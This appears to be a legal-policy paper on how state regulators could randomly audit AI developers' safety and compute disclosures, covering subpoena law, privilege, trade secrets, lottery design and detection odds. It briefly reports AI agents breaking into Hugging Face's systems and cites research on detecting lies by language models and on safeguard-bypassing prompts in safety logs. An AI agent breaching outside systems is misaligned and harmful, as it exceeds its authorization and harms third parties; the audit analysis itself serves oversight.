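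The definition of training compute affects which records are relevant. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but not safety evaluations or failed research experiments. California's definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. A California regulator could still ask for the synthetic-data logs, because it would need them to decide whether generating that data counts.

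European rules let providers estimate their total compute to within 30 percent. For a reported figure of 9.2 × 10^25, that allows a true total from about 6.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. An estimate that satisfies the European rules might therefore be too imprecise to establish whether a state law applies. But according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers must keep records of how they made the estimate. A developer that sells its model in Europe should already have much of what an American auditor would request, which weakens any objection that the request is too burdensome.

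These records matter because regulators have little other evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. H100 chips have performance counters, but these were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites estimates that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

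Cloud invoices are the best outside check for now, because the cloud company has its own reasons to record usage accurately. The example above should produce invoices for about 64.8 million chip-hours. A much larger bill would justify a question, but it would not prove that the developer lied, since the extra hours may have gone to experiments. As Ansari points out, one provider's records do not cover work done elsewhere, and a developer that owns its data center has no cloud invoice. An auditor could compare that developer's logs with its electricity bills, though the bills do not separate training from other computing.

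The auditor would need token counts but not the training text, because the text's content does not affect the compute calculation. The case for demanding source code is stronger under such a lenient relevance test, since the code determines which operations the chips perform. But the auditor could normally find the answer in the settings file and logs, so a demand for all the code would be excessive unless those records conflicted.

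### Checking one safety claim

Suppose a developer's transparency report says, "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance before release." The claim is true only if the company ran a test on that subject, on that model, before the release date. A regulator could reasonably ask for:

- the test plan, including the number and type of questions
- dated logs of the model's answers and scores
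- identifiers for the version tested and the version released
- a list of changes made to the model between the test and the release
- the sign-off that approved the release, with any conditions attached
- results the company discarded, and its reasons for discarding them
- any report by an outside evaluator

Version records could reveal the most important problem, which is that the developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released. If it tested a model in March, trained it further in April and released it in May, its disclosure might be literally true of the March version but misleading about the product. The auditor would then need to know how much the April training changed the model.

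Discarded results are relevant because the state laws forbid misleading statements as well as false ones. The SEC's order in *Arthur Young* also covered omissions. A developer might have a good reason to discard a run, such as a software failure, but the auditor cannot judge that reason without seeing the run. The laws also excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so messages about the test between the testers and the person who approved the report are relevant because they could show whether that person knew about a bad result.

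Whether logs are enough depends on what the auditor wants to establish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared three audit tasks while varying how much of the model the auditor could see, the number of examples it had and the size of the analysis program it could use.

In one task, a dishonest developer answered an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. Researchers trained 1,500 small models to simulate this. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many examples it had. Seeing the models' internal calculations helped considerably.

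In another task, the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no internal access. With 100 conversations and access to one layer of each model's internal calculations, it scored 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and the same access, it scored 0.98. But detectors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In a third task, measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, internal access helped very little.

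These results are evidence against a fixed rule about how much access an auditor should get. The experiments did not test company records, though Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend the method to logs and internal documents. By analogy, a file of safe-looking answers does not prove that the released model produced them, so an auditor would want version identifiers and raw run records. Running new tests on the model would raise separate legal questions.

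### When a demand becomes too broad

In *Oklahoma Press*, and again in *Arthur Young*, the Supreme Court called for documents "adequate, but not excessive, for the purposes of the relevant inquiry". For the biology claim, the records listed above would probably meet that standard, as would messages about the test from the month before release.

A demand for every message the safety team sent that year would be much harder to defend. Most of the messages would concern other models and other risks, and the developer would have to review them all for private or privileged material. A demand for "all documents relating to safety" would be even harder to defend, because documents about almost any engineering decision at an AI company could fit that description. The demand for letters and telegrams in *American Tobacco* had the same problem.

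*Arthur Young* shows that a court may enforce a very large demand, but the SEC was investigating a company's finances over six years. A regulator checking one sentence in a disclosure cannot use the case to justify a demand that broad. It should first ask for the records closest to the claim. If the dates or versions do not match, it can cite the mismatch as a specific reason to ask for more.

A judge can also narrow an excessive demand without rejecting the whole subpoena. The trial judge in *Texaco* limited some categories to a random sample of 100 of about 225 gas fields. The appeals court overturned those limits, so a developer has no right to such a compromise, but an agency could offer one to avoid a long dispute.

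### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

A competitor could learn from compute logs how efficiently a developer trains its models. Safety logs could be more dangerous, since they might contain working instructions from a model for making a pathogen, or the prompts that got past its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues identify trade secrets and privacy as major reasons companies resist giving auditors access.

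Neither concern usually defeats a subpoena, because trade secrets are not absolutely privileged. The law instead restricts what officials may do with them. By statute, a federal official who discloses trade secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. Companies facing an FTC case relied on that statute in a filing and warned that disclosure would destroy their trade secrets (FTC, 2005).

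The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects commercial information at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A separate statute protects material that the FTC obtains by compulsory process in an investigation.

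State protection is less certain because the exemptions in the three AI laws cover the reports developers file and do not clearly extend to the logs behind them. In California, the developer could instead rely on the Public Records Act's exemption for the attorney general's investigation records. New York and Illinois have general exemptions for trade secrets. A legislature that authorized random audits could resolve this by extending its AI law's exemption to all records obtained in an audit.

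California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol and give the attorney general access to it.

Secrecy rules may not be enough to protect the most dangerous material, because a state agency that stored it would become a target for hackers. The auditor could instead read logs containing such material at the developer's offices, as the SEC had to do with Arthur Young's papers. The developer could first hand over dates, version numbers and scores, with the hazardous text removed. A cleared specialist could then go on site to compare a few complete answers with their scores. An agency could also voluntarily adopt the terms set by the trial judge in *Texaco*. Only staff assigned to the investigation could inspect confidential documents, and they had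 to use them only for that investigation and return them at the end.

On-site access can be too restrictive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Those terms governed a voluntary investigation, whereas an agency with a subpoena can agree to read records on site without letting the developer choose the agency's questions or edit its findings.

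### Lawyer-client privilege

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Unlike a trade-secret claim, it can allow a company to withhold a relevant document from the agency entirely. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had its lawyers ask managers about payments to foreign officials, and the IRS issued a summons for their written answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged but the underlying facts were not, so the IRS could question the managers about those facts itself.

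Test logs are records of what happened that engineers make for engineering purposes, so a developer cannot make them privileged by sending a copy to its general counsel. A lawyer's memo on whether the published summary complies with SB 53, however, would almost certainly be privileged.

Attorney-client privilege may protect some internal safety reviews. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the D.C. Circuit protected a defense contractor's internal investigation because getting legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though regulations also required a compliance program. California courts look at the dominant purpose of the attorney-client relationship, and under *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) a judge generally cannot order a company to reveal a communication in order to decide whether it is privileged. A developer could therefore have a strong claim to withhold a review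 that its lawyers led. The regulator would do better to request the logs and version records the lawyers used.

A review by engineers with no lawyer involved has much less protection. Some companies have argued for a separate privilege for honest self-criticism, on the theory that disclosure would discourage it. The D.C. Circuit refused to apply one against the FTC in *FTC v. TRW* (1980). The concern is still reasonable, because a developer that expects every critical memo to reach a regulator may write fewer of them. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking for test results first, and requesting internal criticism only if the results did not support the developer's report.

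A company that says it relied in good faith on its lawyers' advice when it published a false statement generally has to disclose that advice. A company that volunteers privileged documents to the government may also have to give them to its opponents in other lawsuits. Westinghouse gave federal investigators the results of an internal investigation into bribery, and in 1991 the Third Circuit held that it could no longer withhold them from the Philippine government, which was suing it. A developer facing private lawsuits over its chatbot would therefore have good reason to refuse an auditor's request for privileged documents, even if it had nothing to hide from the auditor.

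## Random selection as protection against arbitrary targeting

A company can defeat an agency's demand for records by proving that officials made it for an improper reason, such as harassment. That is much harder to prove when a lottery picked the company. The agency does not have to select companies at random, though, because the subpoena tests do not cover its choice of company.

### Neutral selection is optional for records

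United Space Alliance, a federal contractor in human spaceflight, tried to establish that the government could demand a company's records only if it had selected the company neutrally. In August 2009, a Labor Department office that polices job discrimination by contractors began reviewing the company's site at Cape Canaveral. The office asked for pay figures grouped by race and sex and ran them through its standard screening formula, which showed no sign of discrimination.

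Officials thought they saw a pattern anyway. A supervisor did his own calculations and found that 75.7 percent of the women worked in job groups where women earned less on average, while only 17.7 percent of the men worked in groups where men earned less. The office asked for more detailed pay data, and the company refused.

In *United Space Alliance, LLC v. Solis* (2011), United Space argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that a demand for its records was really an inspection warrant. To get such a warrant without evidence of a violation, an agency must show that it chose the site under a neutral plan. Judge Royce Lamberth held that this rule applies when inspectors enter private premises. An order to send in records has to meet only the subpoena standard, which he said "focuses on the breadth of the subpoena rather than the motivation for its issuance".

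The company also said that it would have agreed to the office's initial request only if the office had selected it neutrally. Lamberth answered that the company had never stated that condition. He also rejected the claim that the office was taking revenge on United Space for challenging its methods in an earlier review. That review had closed three years before the new one began, and the timing alone did not suggest a vindictive motive.

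Unlike a federal contractor, an AI developer has not agreed to open its records. This difference matters less because Lamberth assumed that the ordinary Fourth Amendment standard applied and upheld the demand under it.

### What a company must prove

The improper-purpose defense comes from *Powell*. The Supreme Court said an agency abuses the process if it issues a summons to harass a taxpayer, to pressure the taxpayer into settling a separate dispute, or for any other purpose that casts doubt on the agency's good faith.

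An improper purpose is hard to prove because officials can have more than one motive. In *United States v. Turner*, a federal appeals court said that the IRS could issue a summons with "harassing aspects" if the summons was also meant to determine how much tax someone owed. The taxpayer could defeat the summons for bad faith only by showing that the IRS had no valid civil purpose, or that it had already recommended or begun a prosecution.

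Most of the evidence about an official's motives is in the agency's own files, so the parties often fight first over whether the company may question officials. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer may question the responsible officials if he can point to specific facts or circumstances that plausibly raise an inference of bad faith. Circumstantial evidence can be enough, but the taxpayer must offer more than a bare accusation.

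Suppose an attorney general criticizes one AI developer in several speeches and then demands the test logs behind its latest summary, but demands nothing similar from its competitors. If the developer cited the speeches, the timing and the lack of similar demands, a court following *Clarke* might well let it question the attorney general's staff. The developer could still lose, because checking whether a summary is true is a legitimate purpose even for an official who dislikes the company.

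### The lawyer who doubted the computer

When the IRS chose Bernard Fensterwald for an unusually thorough audit, he alleged that it might be retaliation. He had more reason than most taxpayers to suspect this. He had been chief counsel to a Senate committee that investigated illegal activities by the IRS, and some years later he represented James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, when McCord made the revelations that helped expose the conspiracy. The IRS said that a computer had picked him at random.

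In *United States v. Fensterwald* (1977), the trial judge would not let Fensterwald put written questions to the IRS. The D.C. Circuit said he was entitled to limited information about how the IRS had selected him. It did not give every taxpayer this right, because the burden on the IRS would be too great, but it considered Fensterwald's position different because of his history, much of which was public.

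The court did not consider the claim of random selection sufficient on its own. If the claim was true, the court said, the IRS should be able to prove it easily with the computer records that first produced Fensterwald's name. A knowledgeable official could also describe the selection under oath.

An AI developer in a public fight with a regulator would be in much the same position as Fensterwald. If the regulator had kept a record of the random draw, it could quickly answer a claim that it had targeted the company. Without that record, its staff might have to answer questions about every conversation they'd had about the company.

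### The Justice Department and gender-related care

The most important recent disputes over improper purpose concern subpoenas about gender-related medical care for minors, and they don't involve random selection. In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders opposing this care. That summer the Justice Department announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provided it. The department said it was investigating possible health-care fraud and misleading claims about drugs. Many of the providers said the department was trying to frighten them into stopping the care, and several trial judges agreed.

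One recipient was QueerDoc, a telehealth company in Washington state. It did not dispute that Congress had given the department the power to issue the subpoena. The trial judge quashed it anyway because he found that the department's real purpose was to end the care.

On August 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed the district court by two votes to one in *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026). Judge Carlos Bea wrote that a president may align the Justice Department's enforcement priorities with his policies, and that the goal of ending the gender-affirming care at issue was not improper in itself. The majority concluded that QueerDoc "has not met its heavy burden", according to Mealey's *Split 9th Circuit Gives DOJ Win In Gender-Affirming Care Subpoena Dispute* (2026). Judge Richard Paez dissented, writing that the president's right to oppose a practice did not entitle the department to issue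 "pretextual subpoenas".

The Ninth Circuit sent QueerDoc's case back to the trial judge to consider other arguments. QueerDoc also says the subpoena is too broad and burdensome. Its lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026) that the ruling was the first by an appeals court on these subpoenas.

Other courts may disagree. Law & Crime's *Appeals court shrugs off complex legal battle over transgender child records* describes a subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital that a trial judge in Texas enforced on the day the department asked him to. A trial judge in Rhode Island then quashed it, partly because she found its purpose improper. The First Circuit heard appeals over that subpoena and one to Boston Children's Hospital on October 7, 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States*.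 It apparently had not decided them by early December.

The Justice Department also asked the Fourth Circuit to revive a subpoena to Children's National Hospital (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asks 4th Circ. To Revive Children's Hospital Subpoena*). In August it dropped a similar appeal in the Third Circuit, leaving in place an order protecting patient records at a Pittsburgh children's hospital (Law360, *DOJ Drops 3rd Circ. Bid For Pa. Hospital Trans Patient Info*).

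For now, an official's speeches about the dangers of AI would do little to help an AI developer in federal court in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. A state court would not have to follow *QueerDoc*, but a regulator would cite it.

Random selection would not have settled these disputes. If the department had drawn 20 clinics by lot from a national list, no clinic could have asked why officials had chosen it over another, but every clinic could still have argued that the whole program was a pretext. Likewise, choosing AI developers at random would not save a state's audit program if its purpose was to drive them out.

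The disputes also show why an agency should not expect judges to take its word. Courts normally presume that officials act properly, but Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted over 60 cases by November 2025 in which courts distrusted what the government told them. Those cases concern one federal administration, and a state regulator would start with more trust, but a record of the random draw would make it less dependent on that trust.

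### Tax returns drawn for research

The closest precedents for random audits of AI disclosures come from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, under which the IRS selected Fensterwald. A computer drew a random sample of several thousand returns, and agents examined them more thoroughly than in an ordinary audit. The IRS wanted to learn where taxpayers made the most mistakes so that it could concentrate its other audits there. When agents found an error, the IRS also collected the missing tax or refunded the overpayment.

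George Flagg, another lawyer, refused to produce the records behind his 1976 return. He argued that the IRS wanted them for research, which the tax code did not mention as a reason for a summons. The trial judge agreed.

In *United States v. Flagg* (1980), the Eighth Circuit reversed the lower court. The agent was trying to find out whether Flagg's return was correct, and the research used the answer. The tax code plainly allowed that inquiry, whatever the IRS did with the result afterward. The court also relied on a separate section that directs the IRS to inquire about everyone who may owe tax. It thought the IRS could not carry out this duty properly if a research motive made a summons invalid.

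A Texas doctor, James Yeoham, and his wife Velma raised the same objection after the IRS summoned records of the family's and his practice's accounts from three banks. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *United States v. First National Bank in Dallas* (1981). It held that a summons is valid if one of its good-faith purposes is to check a specific return, even if research was the reason for the audit, so judges do not have to decide which purpose came first.

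The Fifth Circuit warned in a footnote that the IRS might still have no power to issue a summons solely to collect research data. In an earlier case, the court had refused to enforce a summons asking Humble Oil to identify the owners of all the mineral leases the company had given up in 1970. The IRS wanted to study whether such owners paid their taxes and was not investigating any particular owner.

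An AI regulator can rely on these cases if it demands records to check a particular developer's report and intends to act on any false statement it finds. It may then use the results to estimate how accurate such reports are in general. A survey meant only to produce that estimate would be much riskier. Demanding that a cloud company list its largest customers for a study of who might be near the compute threshold would also be much riskier, because it would closely resemble the summons to Humble Oil.

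The analogy is weaker in other ways. None of the AI statutes directs a regulator to canvass the industry as the tax code directs the IRS to canvass taxpayers. Neither Flagg nor the Yeohams alleged bad faith or challenged the way the computer had chosen them, so the courts never examined the selection. The IRS sample also included several thousand returns, which made it implausible that the agency had set up the program to reach Flagg.

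### Drawing from a very small pool

Perhaps five to ten companies count as large frontier developers. If there are eight and a state draws one each year, each has a 12.5 percent chance of an audit that year. Although everyone can name the candidates, the draw is still neutral in the sense that matters for the improper-purpose defense, because no official chose the company.

An official who writes a selection rule for eight companies knows all of them and could still target one by adding a condition that only it meets. For example, the rule might limit the pool to developers that had more than a certain number of incidents last year, when only one company had that many. A judge could reasonably treat that as choosing a target, even if a computer then made the selection from that pool of one.

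Random selection can also look biased when the pool is small. If one of eight companies is audited each year, the chance that the same company will be selected three years running is 1 in 64. An agency could avoid this by removing each company from the pool after its audit until all eight have been audited. But a company audited in the first year would then know that it wouldn't be audited again for the next seven, and everyone would know in advance which company would be audited in the eighth year.

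A state has several alternatives to drawing one company a year:

| Method | What developers know in advance | What officials could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every developer every year | That they will be audited | How closely they examine each company |
| Draw one developer | Only the odds | Who is in the pool |
| Draw claims from every developer's reports | That they will be audited, but not on which claims | How they divide reports into claims |
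| Draw one developer, weighted by risk | The odds, if the weights are public | The weights |

Auditing every company is the simplest answer to a complaint of targeting, and with eight companies a state might be able to afford it. But an auditor cannot check every sentence in every report, so someone has to decide which claims to examine. A company could then object that officials had picked the claims most likely to embarrass it.

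Selecting individual claims at random avoids most of this problem. The state could audit all eight developers each year and draw five claims at random from each developer's reports. No developer could say the state had singled it out, and officials would not choose which claims to check.

To draw claims at random, the agency would need a numbered list of them, and dividing a report into claims requires judgment. A company that wrote vaguely would also give the state less to check. The agency could reduce both problems by drawing from headings already in the statute, such as the results of a risk assessment or the role of outside evaluators, and by finishing the list before the draw.

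Weighting the draw makes sense if some reports are more likely to be wrong, or would do more harm if they were. If seven companies have one ticket each and the eighth has three, the eighth has a 30 percent chance of selection and each of the others has 10 percent. Federal subpoena law does not forbid such weighting. In *Winters Ranch*, the court upheld subpoenas even though the inspector general had aimed his sample at producers with a motive to cheat.

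A company with a higher chance of selection will want to know who decided that, so the weights should depend on facts an outsider could check, such as the number of models released or errors found in a previous audit, and not on an official's opinion of the company. Such weights might also help in New York, where an agency needs some factual basis for a subpoena. A past error that raised a company's odds is a fact about that company, though no court has considered whether it would be enough.

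### A draw that officials cannot control

If a regulator wants to rely on random selection in court, it should be able to prove that nobody could have steered the result. It could take these steps:

1. Adopt the selection rule as a formal regulation that defines the pool, the number of draws, any weights and the standard list of records to demand.
2. Complete a numbered list of the developers or claims before the draw.
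3. Take the random number from a public source that neither officials nor companies control, at a time named in the rule.
4. Audit whatever the draw selects, with no additions, omissions or second draws.
5. Keep the list, the number, any software and the result, together with a sworn statement from the official who ran the draw.

The rule requiring random selection has to be a formal regulation so that it binds the regulator. United Space also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Labor Department office had bound itself to use only its standard screening formula, and so could not demand more data after the formula found nothing. Lamberth explained that federal agencies must obey their formally adopted regulations. But this office had described the formula only in less formal documents, including a web page and an internal directive, so it was free to consider other evidence. A regulator that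 promised random selection only on its website might likewise be free to abandon it, and companies would have less reason to trust the promise.

A formal rule also creates a risk for the agency. If staff draw a company's name a day late or from the wrong list, the company can argue that the agency broke its own regulation. The rule should therefore be short enough for staff to follow exactly.

For a pool of eight, the agency could make the draw without a computer by numbering the companies from 0 to 7 and using the six digits from two named lottery drawings. If the digits were 471926, the agency would divide that number by eight. The remainder is 6, so it would audit company 6. Each remainder is equally likely, and anyone can check the result with a calculator.

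Drawing claims from long lists would require software that starts from a number called a seed. The same list, program and seed always produce the same selection, so a judge's expert could repeat the draw. The seed must come from outside the agency, because an official who could choose it privately might keep trying seeds until the company he wanted came up, which would take about eight attempts on average in a pool of eight. If the list of claims is confidential, the agency can publish a digital fingerprint of the file before the draw, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list.

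Officials must not be able to add an unfriendly company to the lottery's results or remove a friendly one, because either would be a deliberate choice. An official who receives a tip about a company that was not drawn can open a for-cause audit and label it as one. If he presents it as random and the company finds out, the company will have the evidence of bad faith it needs to challenge the audit.

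Even after a fair draw, officials could ask one company for five test logs and another for five years of email. The standard list of records prevents this unequal treatment. Officials who want more than the list should write down the reason.

The record of the draw would matter most if the draw selected a company already in a legal dispute with the state. If California's attorney general audited OpenAI's latest summary while suing the company, OpenAI could argue that he was trying to pressure it into settling, which is one of the abuses named in *Powell*. He could answer with the lottery numbers, but they would prove only how he chose the company, not what he meant to do with its records. He would therefore be wise to keep the auditors separate from the lawyers handling the lawsuit.

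## What random audits detect when there are few developers

A fair lottery makes a random audit easier to defend in court, but doesn't mean the audit will find much. A state that checked a random tenth of the claims in AI developers' reports would probably find a false one if there were many, but would usually miss it if there were only one. The penalties in current state laws are also too small for such a check to deter a developer with a lot to gain from lying. Because there are so few developers, a state could instead check the most important claims from every company each year, along with a random sample of the rest.

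### The odds of drawing a false claim

Suppose the reports of eight large developers contain 25 checkable claims each, or 200 in all. Call the number of claims on file N, the number of false ones K, and the number the state draws n. The chance of drawing at least one false claim is:

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of sets of n claims that the state could draw. C(N − K, n) is the number of those sets that contain only true claims. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the draw misses every false claim.

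If 10 of the 200 claims are false and the state draws 20, the first claim drawn has a 190 in 200 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 189 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about a 34 percent chance that all 20 claims are true, so the state has about a 66 percent chance of drawing at least one false claim.

If only one claim is false, the chance of finding it falls to 10 percent. That claim may matter more than all the others, but random selection gives every claim the same chance of being checked. A false statement that a model passed its biological-weapons tests is as likely to be missed as a wrong release date. The state would have to check 100 claims to have an even chance of finding the false one.

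A random sample with no false claims is weak evidence that the reports are accurate. Even if 26 of the 200 claims were false, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

The chance of detection also depends on how the state spreads its checks. It could randomly select one company and check all 25 of its claims, or check three random claims from each of the eight companies, for a total of 24. If only one claim is false, either method has about a 12 percent chance of checking it. But if one company made 10 false claims, selecting a single company would catch it only 12.5 percent of the time, while checking three claims from each would find at least one of the 10 about 80 percent of the time. Auditing one company is probably cheaper, since the auditors have to learn only one set of systems, but with so few developers it makes the state much less likely to catch a company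 that makes many false claims.

### Recognizing a false claim

An auditor who draws a false claim may still believe it. If the auditor recognizes half of the false claims examined, the odds get worse:

| Claims checked, out of 200 | 10 false: draws at least one | 10 false: recognizes at least one | 1 false: draws it | 1 false: recognizes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 95% | 74% | 25% | 12.5% |
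| 100 | 99.9% | 95% | 50% | 25% |

The best evidence on what auditors miss comes from tax audits. After Congress objected to the burden of the older research audits that had selected Fensterwald and Flagg, the IRS replaced them in 2000 with the National Research Program. The first round covered about 47,000 individual returns for 2001, according to *Tax Administration* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). More recent rounds have used a random sample of about 13,000 taxpayers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

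The program measures how much of their true tax liability people report correctly on returns filed on time. Its examiners record every error, however small, including those that cost the taxpayer money. Because examiners don't find everything, the IRS adjusts the results statistically. For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost each year to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). By the IRS's estimate, examiners found only about 52 percent of the lost tax.

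That percentage measures dollars, not false statements, and GAO criticized the IRS for not studying why examiners miss so much. Still, it makes 50 percent a reasonable guess for the detection rate of an auditor of AI developers. The rate would vary a lot by claim. An auditor can compare the date of a test with the date of a release, but would find it much harder to show that a company didn't believe its own judgment that a risk was low.

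Tax examiners can also check returns against what employers and banks report to the IRS, and people report their income most accurately when those reports exist. An AI auditor would mostly lack outside records like these. Cloud invoices could provide them for training compute, but nobody outside a developer routinely reports the results of its safety tests.

GAO's yearly audit of lobbyists is closer in size to an AI audit. The U.S. Code's *Annual audits and reports by Comptroller General* (2024) requires GAO to audit lobbyists' compliance "through a random sampling" of their public filings. GAO doesn't need prior suspicion, but it can only ask for documents. If a lobbyist refuses, GAO may tell Congress.

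For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), published in June, the office sampled 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports and 160 of 35,735 reports on political contributions. It estimated that:

- lobbyists had documents to support the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports
- they had documents for all the people listed as lobbying in 80 percent
- about 22 percent of quarterly reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job
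- 7 percent of contribution reports left out at least one contribution

Lobbyists have no duty to keep records supporting what they file, so a missing document doesn't prove that a report is false. AI auditors could have the same problem with test logs, so a legislature that wanted random audits to work would have to require companies to keep those logs.

GAO could identify contributions missing from lobbyists' reports because the Federal Election Commission has a separate database of contributions. GAO had no such source for the outside organizations that help pay for lobbying, so it had to rely on what lobbyists told it.

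GAO also had spare reports, which it drew on when it dropped one from the sample because the lobbyist was unable to take part. A regulator overseeing eight developers has no spares, and a company with something to hide would have the most reason to decline. Relying on voluntary cooperation is therefore a much bigger weakness in a small pool, and a regulator would need the power to compel production.

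### When an audit deters

A company that cares only about money will report honestly if lying costs more than it brings in. For one false claim, the condition is:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from misreporting

The audit probability is the chance that the state selects the claim for audit, and the detection probability is the chance that the auditor then recognizes it as false. With a 10 percent audit probability, a 50 percent detection probability and a $1 million penalty, lying has an expected cost of $50,000. That is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, which is roughly where the state laws' heavier duties begin.

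The true figure would be lower, because $1 million is the maximum penalty under SB 53 and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. To deter a lie worth $10 million at these odds, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. More audits alone would not be enough, because even if the state checked every claim and recognized every false one, a $1 million penalty would deter only lies worth less than $1 million.

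A daily penalty could make a large difference, depending on when the count starts. If a law counted each day a false claim went uncorrected as a separate violation, a claim that stood for 90 days could cost $90 million, and the expected cost at the same odds would be $4.5 million. The company would also have a reason to correct the claim before auditors selected it. If the count started only when the company refused to hand over records, the penalty would discourage stalling but add little to the cost of the original lie.

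Publicity works like an additional penalty. If exposure would cost a developer $200 million in lost contracts, it adds $10 million to the expected cost at the same odds. But customers never see the confidential quarterly summaries and would not learn that one was false unless the state sued or the law let the state publish the result. A legislature could allow the regulator to publish a short finding on each audited claim without releasing the underlying records.

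Some evidence suggests that large, visible penalties change what other companies report. In the late 1980s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to the economist David Levine's testimony in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed. But a regulator that starts auditing AI incident reports should expect reported incidents to rise, and shouldn't assume that the models have become more dangerous.

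Lobbyists mostly comply despite facing almost no deterrent. A quarterly report has about a 1 in 700 chance of selection, and the maximum civil penalty is $200,000 per violation, so the expected penalty for a false report would be less than $300 even if audits caught every false report they examined. Federal prosecutors reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions under the lobbying law in 2025. Yet most of the filings GAO checked were well documented, and 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered said that complying was at least somewhat easy. The deterrence condition matters more for an AI developer whose honest report could delay a launch than for a filer with little to lose from reporting honestly.

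Because there are few developers, a state can improve its odds of catching false claims of the most important types without doing more checks. Its selection rule could name two types of claim as decisive, such as the results of biological-weapons and loss-of-control tests. The state would use 16 checks a year to cover both types at all eight companies, and draw the other four from the remaining 184 claims. The chance of discovering a single false decisive claim would then rise from 5 percent to 50 percent, and the expected cost of making it from $50,000 to $500,000. Each of the other claims would have only about a 2 percent chance of selection, so companies could be more careless with those.

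### What random inspections changed at workplaces

An inspection may improve a company's behavior even if the threat of one does not. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had not been chosen. They measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of company injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

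The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries a year afterward, and their injury costs fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or a company's chances of survival.

Levine described the design as the "gold standard", but the Department of Labor's review of the study rated the evidence only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the workplaces, so they had to build a comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. If a regulator kept the list and result of each draw to defend itself in court, researchers wouldn't have to build their own comparison group.

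A later study of federal inspections avoided it too. OSHA had chosen which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect by lottery, and the study followed 13,251 of these hazardous workplaces. Injuries that kept people off work fell by about 3 percent at the workplaces the lottery chose, or 4 percent at those that inspectors visited, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, called this result highly suggestive but not strong evidence, because it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

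The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger reduction of 9 percent in serious injuries over five years. The difference may come partly from how the researchers treated workplaces that lost the lottery but had an inspection later, as 24 percent did within three years. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

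None of these figures measures deterrence across an industry. Levine said that his method could not show how the threat of an inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* comes closer, finding that one random federal inspection reduced the rate of injuries involving days off work by 2.2 percent at the same company's other sites over the next four years. An audit of one AI team's test records might similarly make other teams at that company more careful, but the finding is not evidence that a competitor would change anything.

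Workplace inspectors also examined hazards directly and could make employers fix them. An auditor of disclosures would lack these advantages, and might confirm that a developer accurately reported a dangerous test result without making the model any safer.

A state could not run a similar study on AI developers. Levine and his colleagues needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4 percent change, and no statistical method would give a reliable answer with only eight companies. It would also be difficult to compare the share of false claims from year to year. GAO warns that even its sample of about 100 lobbying reports is too small to reliably show changes over time.

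### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

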